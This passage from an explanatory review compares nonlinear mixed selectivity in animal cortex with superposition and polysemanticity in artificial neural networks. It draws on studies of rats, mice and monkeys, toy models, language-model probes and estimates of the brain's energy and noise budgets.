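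David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland (2014) found a category-free code in the rat's posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in decisions that draw on several senses. Their rats judged whether flashes, clicks or both came at a high or a low rate. Single neurons' responses depended on both the rat's choice and the type of stimulus. To test whether the neurons formed clusters, the researchers measured how closely each neuron's response profile resembled the profiles most like it. The resemblance was about what random mixing of the variables would produce. Both the choice and the stimulus type could still be decoded from the population's activity.

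Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in valuing outcomes. They trained rats on a task that combined perceptual judgments with differing rewards. A clustering analysis sorted the neurons into distinct groups, each matching one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that project to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, carried a single variable, the overall value of the choice. This is strong evidence because the researchers identified these cells by their connections rather than their responses, so the clustering method couldn't have produced the match.

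A workshop on the subject at the 2023 Cosyne conference was heated, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. The article adds that older studies might have found too many specialists because researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can overlook quieter cells that respond to a range of things. The studies were also hard to compare because they used different animals, brain regions and tasks.

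*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, first posted in 2024) removed most of these differences by using recordings that a consortium of laboratories had made across 43 regions of mouse cortex while all the mice did the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward. The image appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials, and on the right 80% of the time in others. The 2024 version covers 13,733 neurons, and Posani and colleagues later gave the total as over 14,000 units.

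The researchers summarized each neuron by eight numbers for how strongly it followed the side and contrast of the image, the block, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. Within each region, they grouped neurons with similar profiles and scored how well separated the groups were. A long, thin cloud of points can score well even if it contains no real groups, so they compared each score with scores from artificial clouds that had the same average and overall shape but no groups.

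Only three regions passed this test: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Clustering tended to weaken from sensory regions to cognitive ones, with a correlation of −0.63 between a region's clustering and its position in this hierarchy. Even in the three regions that passed, the clusters weren't groups of pure detectors. In the primary visual cortex, the variables that best separated the clusters included the mouse's whisker movements and the current block of trials.

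When the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, clusters reappeared, because different regions specialize in different variables. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a press release for the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Posani compares this to maps of voters' opinions, in which regions differ clearly but each contains a mixture of views. In July, Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) reported the finding as showing that most neurons are generalists.

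The study doesn't refute Hirokawa and colleagues. At least one orbitofrontal region showed no significant clustering, but the mice's task didn't measure confidence or vary the reward as the rats' task did, so the study couldn't test for clustering around those variables. The statistical model also explained only about 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, and the clustering test excluded regions with fewer than 50 suitable neurons. Stefano Fusi, a senior researcher on the study, told The Transmitter that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations. The team is working with researchers at Caltech to see whether the results hold in humans.

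Other results suggest that neurons can form a group without all representing one kind of information. Yuma Osako and colleagues trained mice to compare two tones (Life Science Network, *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*, 2026). Neurons in the parietal cortex seemed to store only the first tone. In the prefrontal cortex, one cluster held the tone during the first delay and the planned action during the second. These neurons specialize in holding information in memory, but what they hold can change. Whether such a cluster counts as a category depends on the definition. In *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) attribute seemingly contradictory findings in the field partly to a lack of consistent definitions.

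### From diverse neurons to separable conditions

Posani and colleagues also worked out how clustering limits dimension. If neurons fall into k perfect clusters, each cluster acts like one large neuron, so the activity can't span more than k dimensions. Looser clusters allow more. For M conditions and clusters at random positions, they derived a maximum of

Mk(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

where σ is the spread of neurons within a cluster relative to the spread between clusters. This quantity counts directions according to how evenly the activity's variance is spread over them, so it needn't be a whole number. With 16 conditions and four perfect clusters, it is about 3. If the spread within clusters is as large as the spread between them, it rises to almost 8. When the researchers applied the formula to the recordings, its predictions correlated with the measured dimension across regions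 at 0.72.

They next measured how many distinctions a linear classifier could make. They defined 16 conditions from four yes/no variables and, for each region, merged any conditions that they couldn't tell apart using that region's activity. The number of conditions left ranged from five, in a touch region for the nose, to all 16, in the secondary motor cortex. They then repeatedly divided the remaining conditions at random into two equal groups and recorded the fraction of these divisions that a linear classifier could reproduce with at least 65% accuracy. This fraction, called the shattering dimensionality or separability, was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, out of a maximum of 1. Posani (2026), in the talk abstract *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, describes separability as maximal in all regions when counting only the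 information that each region encodes.

These strikingly uniform scores are easier to reach than they may seem. Guessing gives 50%, so 65% is a low threshold, and a region only has to separate conditions that it has already been shown to distinguish in pairs. The same score also implies far more readouts in the motor region than in the touch region, because the motor region's 16 conditions can be split into equal halves in 6,435 ways, while the touch region's five conditions can be split into groups of two and three in only ten.

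High separability may not show that the brain evolved or learned to mix variables, either. Posani and colleagues note that random connections with a suitable nonlinearity already produce high-dimensional activity. Churchland, who helped collect the recordings but didn't analyse them, similarly told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organize because its axons don't need precise targets. Cortex may therefore have diverse mixed tuning by default. The theory would then need to explain why evolution and learning don't remove it. Possible reasons are that it allows flexible readout and resists noise.

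### The cost of high dimension

A population that separates every condition from every other can make it hard for an animal to apply what it has learned to a new situation. Suppose a reader learns to detect a from the two conditions in which b is "no", and is then tested on the two in which b is "yes". With the pure neurons A and B, it learns to rely on A and still works in the new conditions. But in a fully mixed code with one neuron per condition, the two neurons it learned from are both silent in the new conditions, so it has no basis for detecting a.

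Intermediate codes can offer some of both advantages. Suppose the nonlinear neuron C, read alongside A and B, fires at rate c when both variables are "yes". A reader that learns a while b is "no" gives C no weight, so it generalizes. A reader that learns a while b is "yes" gives C some weight and sets its threshold halfway between the two training conditions, so it generalizes to the cases where b is "no" only if c is less than 1. Any c above zero makes XOR possible, but weaker firing makes the XOR readout more vulnerable to noise. The gap between the two sides of the XOR problem is 0.41 when c is 1 and 0.24 when c is 0.5.

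Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for such intermediate codes in monkeys by recording neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas. The monkeys learned which action to take for each of four pictures and whether to expect a reward. From time to time, without warning, all the associations switched to a second set, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden context. After experiencing the switch on some pictures, they could adjust their responses to the others.

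They called a variable abstract if a linear decoder trained to read it in some conditions could also read it in conditions it had never seen. For example, a decoder for context might be trained on two of the pictures and tested on the others. Context, expected reward and action could all be abstract in this sense, to a degree that depended on the brain area and the moment in the trial. A linear classifier could also decode most of the 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into equal halves, including many that corresponded to nothing in the task. The conditions sat roughly at the corners of a box that was distorted enough to allow arbitrary splits but not enough to prevent generalization. Networks they trained on a simulated version of the task developed a similar geometry.

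The balance can also shift as an animal learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) followed monkeys learning an XOR rule from scratch. Throughout training, the researchers measured how well they could decode each of the 35 ways to split eight conditions into two equal groups. Early in learning, the activity was high-dimensional and its mixing looked random. Later it became low-dimensional and concentrated on the rule, which helped the monkeys apply the rule to new stimuli. High-dimensional activity would let an animal try out many possible rules, and the simpler form would suit it once it knows which rule matters. If this pattern is general, the amount of mixing researchers find in a region depends on how long they trained the animals before recording, so two laboratories studying the same region could disagree only because their training times differed.

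## Why artificial neurons respond to several features, and whether mixed selectivity explains it

Nonlinear mixed selectivity helps a brain that has to react to combinations of a few variables. The cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 seems to serve some other purpose, since it responds to either cats or cars alone. Interpretability researchers usually attribute such units to superposition. Superposition causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other features whose directions overlap with it. The amount of interference depends largely on how often the network's features occur together.

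### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, to represent three features. It can set the features' directions 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for feature 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for feature 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for feature 3. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the two products, and applies a ReLU.

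| Features present | Activity (A, B) | Readout of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Unit A's activity changes with all three features and unit B's with two, so both are polysemantic. Yet the reader recovers any single feature exactly, whatever its strength, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are active at once, the reader underestimates both. If both have strength 1, each reads as 0.5. At strengths of 1 and 0.5, they read as 0.75 and 0, so the weaker one disappears. Three equal features cancel out, and Shi and colleagues note that no reader of any kind could then distinguish them from no features.

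Some of these errors occur because the reader is too simple, not because information is lost. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red at one third of full strength gives the same activity as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. But if every colour contains at most two of the three, each activity point matches only one colour, and a more sophisticated reader could identify that colour.

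The arrangement reduces error when features are rare. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The simple reader's expected squared error, summed over the three features, is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If features 1 and 2 instead get a unit each and feature 3 is always treated as absent, the expected error is p. When each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.01 without, some 66 times as much. Sharing produces more error than the alternative once each feature is present more than about 46% of the time.

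### When training produces superposition

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a small network to compress five features into two units and then recover them through a ReLU. Errors on the more important features counted for more in the loss. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

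The pentagon needs more filtering than the triangle. When one feature is present, it reads as 1, the two on the far side read as −0.81, and its two neighbours read as 0.31, which a ReLU lets through. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the neighbours' readings but also cuts the true one from 1 to 0.69.

Sharing a unit therefore depends on a nonlinear readout as well as on rare features. Shi and colleagues show this with a unit that carries two features as f₁ − f₂, again at strength 1 when present. A ReLU readout recovers feature 1 from positive activity and feature 2 from negative activity, and errs only when both are present. It explains 89% of each feature's variance if the features are present 10% of the time, and 99% if they are present 1% of the time. The best linear readout explains half of the variance, however rare the features are.

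Importance and correlation also affect whether features share dimensions. In a related model by Scherlis and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share. Sharing occurs in this model only if the mean of f⁴ divided by the square of the mean of f², where f is a feature's value, exceeds 3, the ratio for a bell curve. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise zero, the ratio is 1/p, so the feature has to be present less than a third of the time. This threshold is specific to that model's loss. Features that seldom occur together can also share a dimension with less interference, because they can take opposite directions and rarely cancel.

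Real layers have thousands of units, so the overlaps can be small. With many more features than units, the largest overlap between two directions can't be much below 1/√d, where d is the number of units. For 4,096 units that is 1/64, so an absent feature would read as 0.5 only if 32 present features all interfered with it in the same direction. Usually some interference is positive and some negative, so it partly cancels. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, with well-spread directions, a ReLU reader can identify which features are present in every combination of up to roughly √d features, and in nearly all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n, where n is the total number of features. For 4,096 units and a million features, those limits are about 64 and 300, ignoring constant factors.

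Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" how far their results would generalize to real networks. One difficulty is that other mechanisms also produce polysemantic units.

### Polysemantic units with room to spare

One of these mechanisms is the 45-degree rotation described earlier. It can occur even when there are enough units for every feature, and nothing discourages it in a network without a privileged basis.

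*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes a different cause, called incidental polysemanticity. The team's earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a network much like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many hidden units as features. The team trained it on one feature at a time and added a penalty on activity.

Training increases each of a feature's weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. If a step of training adds 1% and the penalty subtracts 0.0007, a weight of 0.10 grows to 0.1003 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0498. The larger weight keeps growing until only one unit represents the feature, usually the one whose weight for it was largest at random initialization.

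In a network with m units, two features have a 1/m probability of starting out with the same strongest unit. If their weights on that unit have the same sign, interference drives at least one feature off it. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the unit's activity positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU can then separate the two features, so training doesn't push either one off the unit. About half of these pairs have opposite signs, so n features should leave about n²/(4m) polysemantic units. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units agreed with the formula, which gives 64 polysemantic units at the smallest width and 4 at the largest.

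Giving the layer as many units as features removes the pressure for superposition, but at that width a quarter of the units in this model are still polysemantic by accident. Reducing the expected number of polysemantic units to one would take about 16,000 units for 256 features. The team suggest instead splitting each polysemantic unit by copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

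A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together in the training data, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. The team agreed that the setup was sensitive to this but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also conceded that penalties on activity are not very common in practice. The 2024 paper partly answers this worry, because it reports that noise in the units can have the same effect. The harmless collisions also rely on negative activity, which a ReLU unit can't have. The team proposed that such a unit could still carry two features if they occurred in different contexts and later layers used the context to tell them apart.

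Some units may also look more polysemantic than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a unit responds to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word form. For example, a unit that fires on the word "bank" would seem to represent both rivers and finance, although it detects one word. Researchers can check for this by varying the word and the meaning separately.

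### Evidence from language models

The most detailed search for superposition in language models before SAEs became common used probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a model's activity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited each probe to a few units, sometimes only one, to find out how many units it takes to read a feature. It tested more than 100 features in seven openly available Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

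Early layers matched the predictions of the theory of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when apart. For each compound, they found many units that fired for it but not when either part was paired with a different word. When they ran much more text through the models, the same units also fired for many unrelated phrases. No single unit reliably indicated "social security", but the summed activity of three units separated it almost perfectly from every other observed word combination. Each of the three responded to a different set of unrelated phrases, so only "social security" activated them all strongly at once.

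Two-word phrases suit superposition particularly well because there are an enormous number of them, but the current word can complete only one at a time. The triangle code makes no errors when only one feature is active.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. A unit that filters out interference should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, some units seemed to respond to a single feature of the context, such as the text being in French or being Go code. Setting the French unit to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 units, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The error on other kinds of text barely changed.

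These results are better evidence of what individual units respond to than of why they do. Twenty-one compound words could fit in a layer without overlapping, so the case for superposition depends on the assumption that the layer also represents a very large number of other phrases. A feature that takes several units to read may also be a combination of simpler features. The researchers' example is "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with three monosemantic units, one for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A unit can also look more specialized than it is. The researchers say they can't prove that even the French unit is monosemantic, since it might respond to something too rare to appear in their samples. One unit in the smallest model fires for many unrelated phrases, but in a very large body of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations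 were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those would have thought it specialized.

A later paper, *Signal in the Noise*, suggests that the mixing is not entirely an accident of random initialization. It used SAEs to find pairs of unrelated features that interfere with each other in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Interventions based on the patterns that both models shared also changed the predictions of other models. If chance alone decided which features share units, separately trained models would rarely agree on the pairs. But because the interventions were based on patterns selected for being shared, the result doesn't show what proportion of the mixing is systematic.

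In a 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much rotation, chance and a shortage of units each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. They also cite a 2021 finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as the inputs that most strongly activate a trained unit. So although lists of what a unit responds to are the usual evidence that it is polysemantic, they are weak evidence about why.

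### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

Researchers sometimes treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as one phenomenon. Black and colleagues do so, and the subtitle of the paper by Lecomte and colleagues promises an "origin story of mixed selectivity". At the level of a single unit's responses the two can look alike. But the theory of nonlinear mixed selectivity and the theory of superposition concern different problems:

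| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the units carry | combinations of a few task variables | many separate features |
| Presence | every variable has a value on every trial | most features are absent from most inputs |
| Number of units | more than the number of variables | fewer than the number of features |
| Nonlinear step | in the unit's own response | in the reader |
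| What the reader does | sorts conditions into classes | recovers the strength of each feature |
| Main cost | more neurons, and poorer generalization if the mixing is strong | errors when features occur together |

The two also affect dimension differently. The nonlinear neuron in the XOR example adds a dimension, while superposition adds none, since a hundred features stored in two units still span only two dimensions. Superposition also makes some classifications impossible, because two of the eight combinations of three features in the triangle code, "none" and "all three", land on the same point. A unit that adds a signal for cats to a signal for cars is closer to a linear mixed neuron, which doesn't help a linear reader. Mixed selectivity therefore doesn't explain why a network would have such a unit.

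Neuroscientists have also studied how well several things can be recovered separately from the same units, which is the task superposition is for. Shi and colleagues review a 2015 study by Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma of neurons that respond to a weighted average of two stimuli. This mixing made both stimuli harder to recover, and in numerical comparisons it hurt recovery more than halving the neurons' response strength or doubling their variability relative to their mean rate.

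A two-neuron example shows why. Suppose one neuron fires at (1 − w)s + wt and the other at ws + (1 − w)t, where s and t are the strengths of the two stimuli and each neuron adds noise with a variance of 1. The best unbiased estimate of s is ((1 − w) × the first rate − w × the second rate)/(1 − 2w). Its error variance is 1 without mixing, 2.5 when w is 0.25, and 13 when w is 0.4. When w is 0.5, the two neurons carry the same signal, so it is impossible to recover s. The 45-degree rotation does not increase the error, because one of its weights is negative, which keeps the two directions at right angles. Orhan and Ma's weights could not be negative, so the directions of the two stimuli were less than 90 degrees apart.

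This is interference in another setting, but it doesn't show that superposition is a bad strategy. Orhan and Ma assumed that both stimuli are present on every trial, and they considered only unbiased and linear estimators. The toy models use a ReLU with a negative constant, which is neither unbiased nor linear, and the one-unit example shows how much better a ReLU can do than a linear reader when features are rare.

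The study shows why evidence for mixed selectivity can't be applied to polysemantic units. Nonlinear mixing can help a linear reader classify combinations of stimuli, as Rigotti and colleagues found, even though averaging makes the individual stimuli harder to recover. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require a function of the stimuli rather than each stimulus separately, but they did not derive this. Johnston and colleagues found that mixing makes coding more reliable, but they studied nonlinear mixing with many extra neurons, whereas superposition assumes a shortage of units.

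### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can test most of these explanations in artificial networks. If a layer's features are merely rotated relative to its units, some rotation should give monosemantic axes, and there should be no more features than units. To establish superposition, researchers have to recover more features than units, and state how they read the features out and how much error they allow. A long list of SAE latents is not enough by itself. Researchers can also construct inputs that combine several features that normally occur separately. Under superposition, later layers should misread these features in ways that are predictable from their overlaps.

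Accidental sharing should depend on the random start. Training the same network from several starting points should pair different features each time, whereas pairings caused by the statistics of the data should recur. Identifying an accident requires looking at the whole layer, which in the accidental case has enough units for every feature. A single pair of features is not enough, because two features with opposite weights on one unit overlap as much as any pair in superposition. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether anyone can distinguish accidental sharing from superposition using only the finished model.

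Neuroscientists can compare individuals and present every combination of a few variables, though they can't retrain a brain from a new starting point. But finding that a cell responds nonlinearly to a combination doesn't rule out the kind of sharing found in artificial networks. For example, a unit with activation max(0, cat + car − 0.5), where cat and car each equal 1 when present and 0 otherwise, gives 0.5 for a cat, 0.5 for a car and 1.5 for both. Its response to the combination counts as nonlinear because 1.5 is more than 0.5 + 0.5, yet it is an ordinary polysemantic unit with a threshold.

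A better clue is whether the cell responds to each part alone. With a constant of −1 instead of −0.5, the same unit is silent for a cat, silent for a car, and active only for both, like the neuron that made XOR possible. To find superposition in a brain, researchers would need to use stimuli with many features that seldom occur together, rather than tasks with three or four variables. They would also need to show that the population carries more separately readable features than it has neurons, which is hard when they record only a small part of it. Behavioural tests might avoid this problem, because if two unrelated features share neurons, showing both at once should cause errors that other pairs do not.

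### Units that mix in both ways

The "social security" units combine the two kinds of mixing. The two variables are the previous word and the current word, which both have a value at every position in the text. A unit that fires for "social" followed by "security", but not for either word with another partner, is nonlinearly mixed in the neuroscientists' sense. The same unit also fires for unrelated phrases, so later layers have to combine it with other units to tell the phrases apart. Mixed selectivity explains why the unit detects phrases instead of words, but not why it detects so many unrelated ones, which superposition explains.

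Elhage and colleagues had already found that a small network can compute while its features are in superposition, using the absolute value function as their example. But computing new features takes more units than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that a network of fixed depth with m units can compute at most on the order of m²/log m simple logical functions from a family such as conjunctions. Ignoring constant factors, computing a million conjunctions takes roughly 3,000 units, whereas the number of dimensions needed to store the results grows only with the logarithm of the number of results.

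Something similar could happen in cortex. A brain area might have too few neurons for Johnston and colleagues' fully mixed code. It could still represent combinations of features if each neuron responded to several combinations that rarely occur in quick succession. Its neurons' responses would then look even less orderly than the theory of mixed selectivity predicts.

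## Energy, noise and sparsity in brains and in trained networks

How many features a unit carries depends partly on how strongly energy use or a training penalty limits its activity, how noisy that activity is, and how many other units there are. These factors are easier to compare between brains and trained networks when they are quantified.

### The cost of a spike

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The restless brain*. Most of that energy goes on signalling. Sodium enters a neuron during each spike, and the transmitter released by the spike lets more ions into the receiving neurons. Pumps then use ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, to push the ions back out.

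In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how a rat's cortex uses energy, assuming that neurons fire four times a second on average. According to *Synapses*, a review, they attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons, 13% to keeping cells at their resting voltage, and 6% to recycling transmitter and to calcium flows.

Attwell and Laughlin assumed, based on the squid's giant axon, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that later measurements put the excess at only about 25%. This correction accounts for almost all of the fall in the estimated energy used per spike, from 384 million ATP molecules in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* to 119 million in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics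 in Neuronal Networks*. Synapses use more energy in the newer budgets, probably because the early calculations assumed that they release transmitter too rarely (*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*). At the same average rate, *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* attributes 22% of energy use to spikes, 20% to resting voltages and about 50% to currents in receiving neurons.

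Spikes and the currents they cause in target neurons accounted for 81% of the old energy budget and account for about 72% of the revised one. Because a neuron can't fire without causing those currents, the revision matters less for coding than it seems to.

In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated from the energy supply of the human cortex that possibly fewer than 1% of its neurons can be substantially active at once. A rough calculation for rodents gives a looser limit. Their neurons fire about 1.5 to 4 spikes per second on average, so if active neurons fired 50 times a second and the rest were silent, 3 to 8% could be active together. Human neurons are larger and use more energy per spike. Lennie also estimated that spikes use more energy than synapses, which later work reversed, but the limit depends on the total energy used per spike. The brain's energy consumption often rises by less than 5% during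 a task, so there seems to be little extra energy available for more activity.

### The cheapest code per bit

In 1996 William Levy and Robert Baxter asked which firing rate carries the most information for the energy it uses. Suppose that in each short slice of time a neuron either fires, with probability p, or stays silent. A silent slice costs 1 unit of energy and a slice with a spike costs r. The neuron then conveys at most

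H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per slice, at an average cost of 1 + (r − 1)p. The information is greatest when the neuron fires half the time. The information per unit of energy is greatest when p = (1 − p)ʳ, which gives much lower rates if spikes are expensive:

| Cost of a spike relative to silence (r) | Best firing probability | Bits per unit of energy, compared with firing half the time |
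|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 times |
| 10 | 16.5% | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 3.3% | 2.5 times |

With slices of 10 milliseconds, and counting the currents that a spike causes, r is about 157 in the 2001 energy budget and 91 in the revised one. The best rates are then about 2.4 and 3.6 spikes per second, close to the averages that researchers record. The agreement is only suggestive, because the calculation treats neurons as noiseless and independent, and the slice length is a choice.

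A neuron's low firing rate (activity sparsity) doesn't determine how many features it responds to. A neuron that is active 3% of the time could respond to one feature present 3% of the time, or to ten unrelated features each present 0.3% of the time. Levy and Baxter's reasoning can even favour sharing a neuron among features. If an active neuron uses 100 times as much energy as a resting one (r = 100), a neuron reserved for a feature present 0.01% of the time conveys only about a thirtieth as many bits per unit of energy as a neuron firing at the best rate, because it uses energy at rest while conveying almost no information. Saving energy favours giving each variable its own neuron when there are enough neurons and firing rates can't go negative, as Whittington and Dorrell argue, but the energy a neuron uses at rest favours giving it several rare features.

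### Noise within and between neurons

The variance of a cortical neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. Suppose a neuron's response ranges from 0 to 20 spikes. The square root of the count then has a standard deviation of about 0.5 at most rates. Responses two standard deviations apart on that scale would be at about 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 spikes, so the neuron has about five distinguishable levels.

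Shi and colleagues give a general limit for codes of this kind. If m units each take values between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be told apart, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. Ten units with five levels each have nearly 10 million states. An artificial unit stored as a 16-bit number can take tens of thousands of values, so noise limits the information it can carry far less than it does for a biological neuron.

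Averaging over many neurons removes noise only if the noise is independent. If each neuron has a noise variance of σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n neurons is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each neuron's response has variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average response is 0.19σ² for ten neurons and 0.109σ² for a hundred. It never falls below 0.1σ², the variance for ten independent neurons. In 1994 Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome found an average correlation of 0.12 between neighbouring neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey's visual cortex. They calculated that pooling more than about 100 such neurons adds little.

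This limit applies to a simple average, and a better decoder can sometimes cancel the shared noise. If one neuron's rate rises with the stimulus as much as another's falls, and a fluctuation raises both rates equally, subtracting one rate from the other removes the fluctuation and doubles the signal. In 2014 Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed that the noise that limits a large population is the part that mimics a change in the stimulus. For example, if a fluctuation alters every neuron's rate just as tilting an edge by one degree would, no decoder can distinguish the two.

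Studies have reached different conclusions about how much this limit matters. In 2020 Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues found that shared noise limited the information that ensembles of 800 to 1,300 neurons in the mouse visual cortex could convey. In 2021 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons there and could decode an edge's orientation to within about 0.35 degrees, nearly 100 times more finely than mice do in behavioural tests. A limit might still exist at a finer scale, but noise in this area can't explain why the mice are so imprecise.

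Noise also reduces the number of features that superposition can pack into the same units. In the pentagon arrangement of five features in two units, a feature that is present reads as 1, but its absent neighbours read as 0.31 rather than 0. If each unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the detection threshold is halfway between those two values, an absent neighbour will be mistaken for a present one about 8% of the time. The rate would be about 2% if the absent feature read as 0 and the threshold were 0.5. Noise doesn't necessarily favour monosemantic neurons, though, because Johnston and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing can protect against it.

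### What a trained network pays for

In a dense network, every unit takes part in the computation for every input. A unit in one of the gated layers of Llama 3.1 8B has two sets of 4,096 input weights and one set of 4,096 output weights, which require 12,288 multiplications for each word or word fragment. The chip performs them even if the unit's activity is zero, so keeping a unit silent does not reduce the computation.

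Trained networks also have little noise when they run, beyond small rounding differences. The randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from how the program picks the next word at the end. Some training methods do add noise, such as dropout, which silences randomly chosen units. A feature carried by a single unit then sometimes vanishes, whereas one spread over four units usually loses only a quarter of its signal, so dropout should favour spreading each feature out. But in experiments by Lecomte and colleagues, noise helped to keep each feature on a single unit, even when several features shared that unit.

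Many transformer units can also go negative. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the usual formula for a gated unit. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activity is

h = u · g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

If g is 2 and u is −1, the activity is −1.76. The argument about offsets therefore doesn't apply to such a unit.

A dense network is trained with a penalty on large weights (weight decay), has a limited number of units, and represents features that are mostly absent. The weight decay penalty does not depend on whether a feature has its own unit. If a later layer reads a feature from one unit with a weight of 1, or from four units with weights of 0.5, the sum of squared weights is 1 either way. A penalty proportional to activity would favour the single unit, because the feature would need a total activity of 1 with one unit and 2 with four for the same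 effect on the later layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that energy use in the brain would also favour single neurons if it rises in proportion to firing rate or more slowly. Weight decay can still affect how features share units. Shi and colleagues review toy models in which it helped to arrange correlated features into clusters and circles.

Units are more likely to respond to several features when a layer has fewer units than features and the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of 40 ReLU units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every unit responded to only one feature. As features became rarer, more units responded to several, and when each feature was present 0.1% of the time, all of them did. This may explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers, where features are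 more specific and so rarer.

### Adding brain-like pressures

The most direct way to imitate a brain's energy constraints is to penalize activity. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, a penalty on total activity removed superposition, but the networks made more errors because they dropped the less important features. The units in Bricken and colleagues' language models remained polysemantic under a similar pressure.

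Another approach is to limit connections, which take up space and energy in a brain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few places, so spreading a feature over many units would use up more of the limited connections.

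The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, then counted the remaining connections. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation mark circuit, one unit detects any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type. Deleting the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

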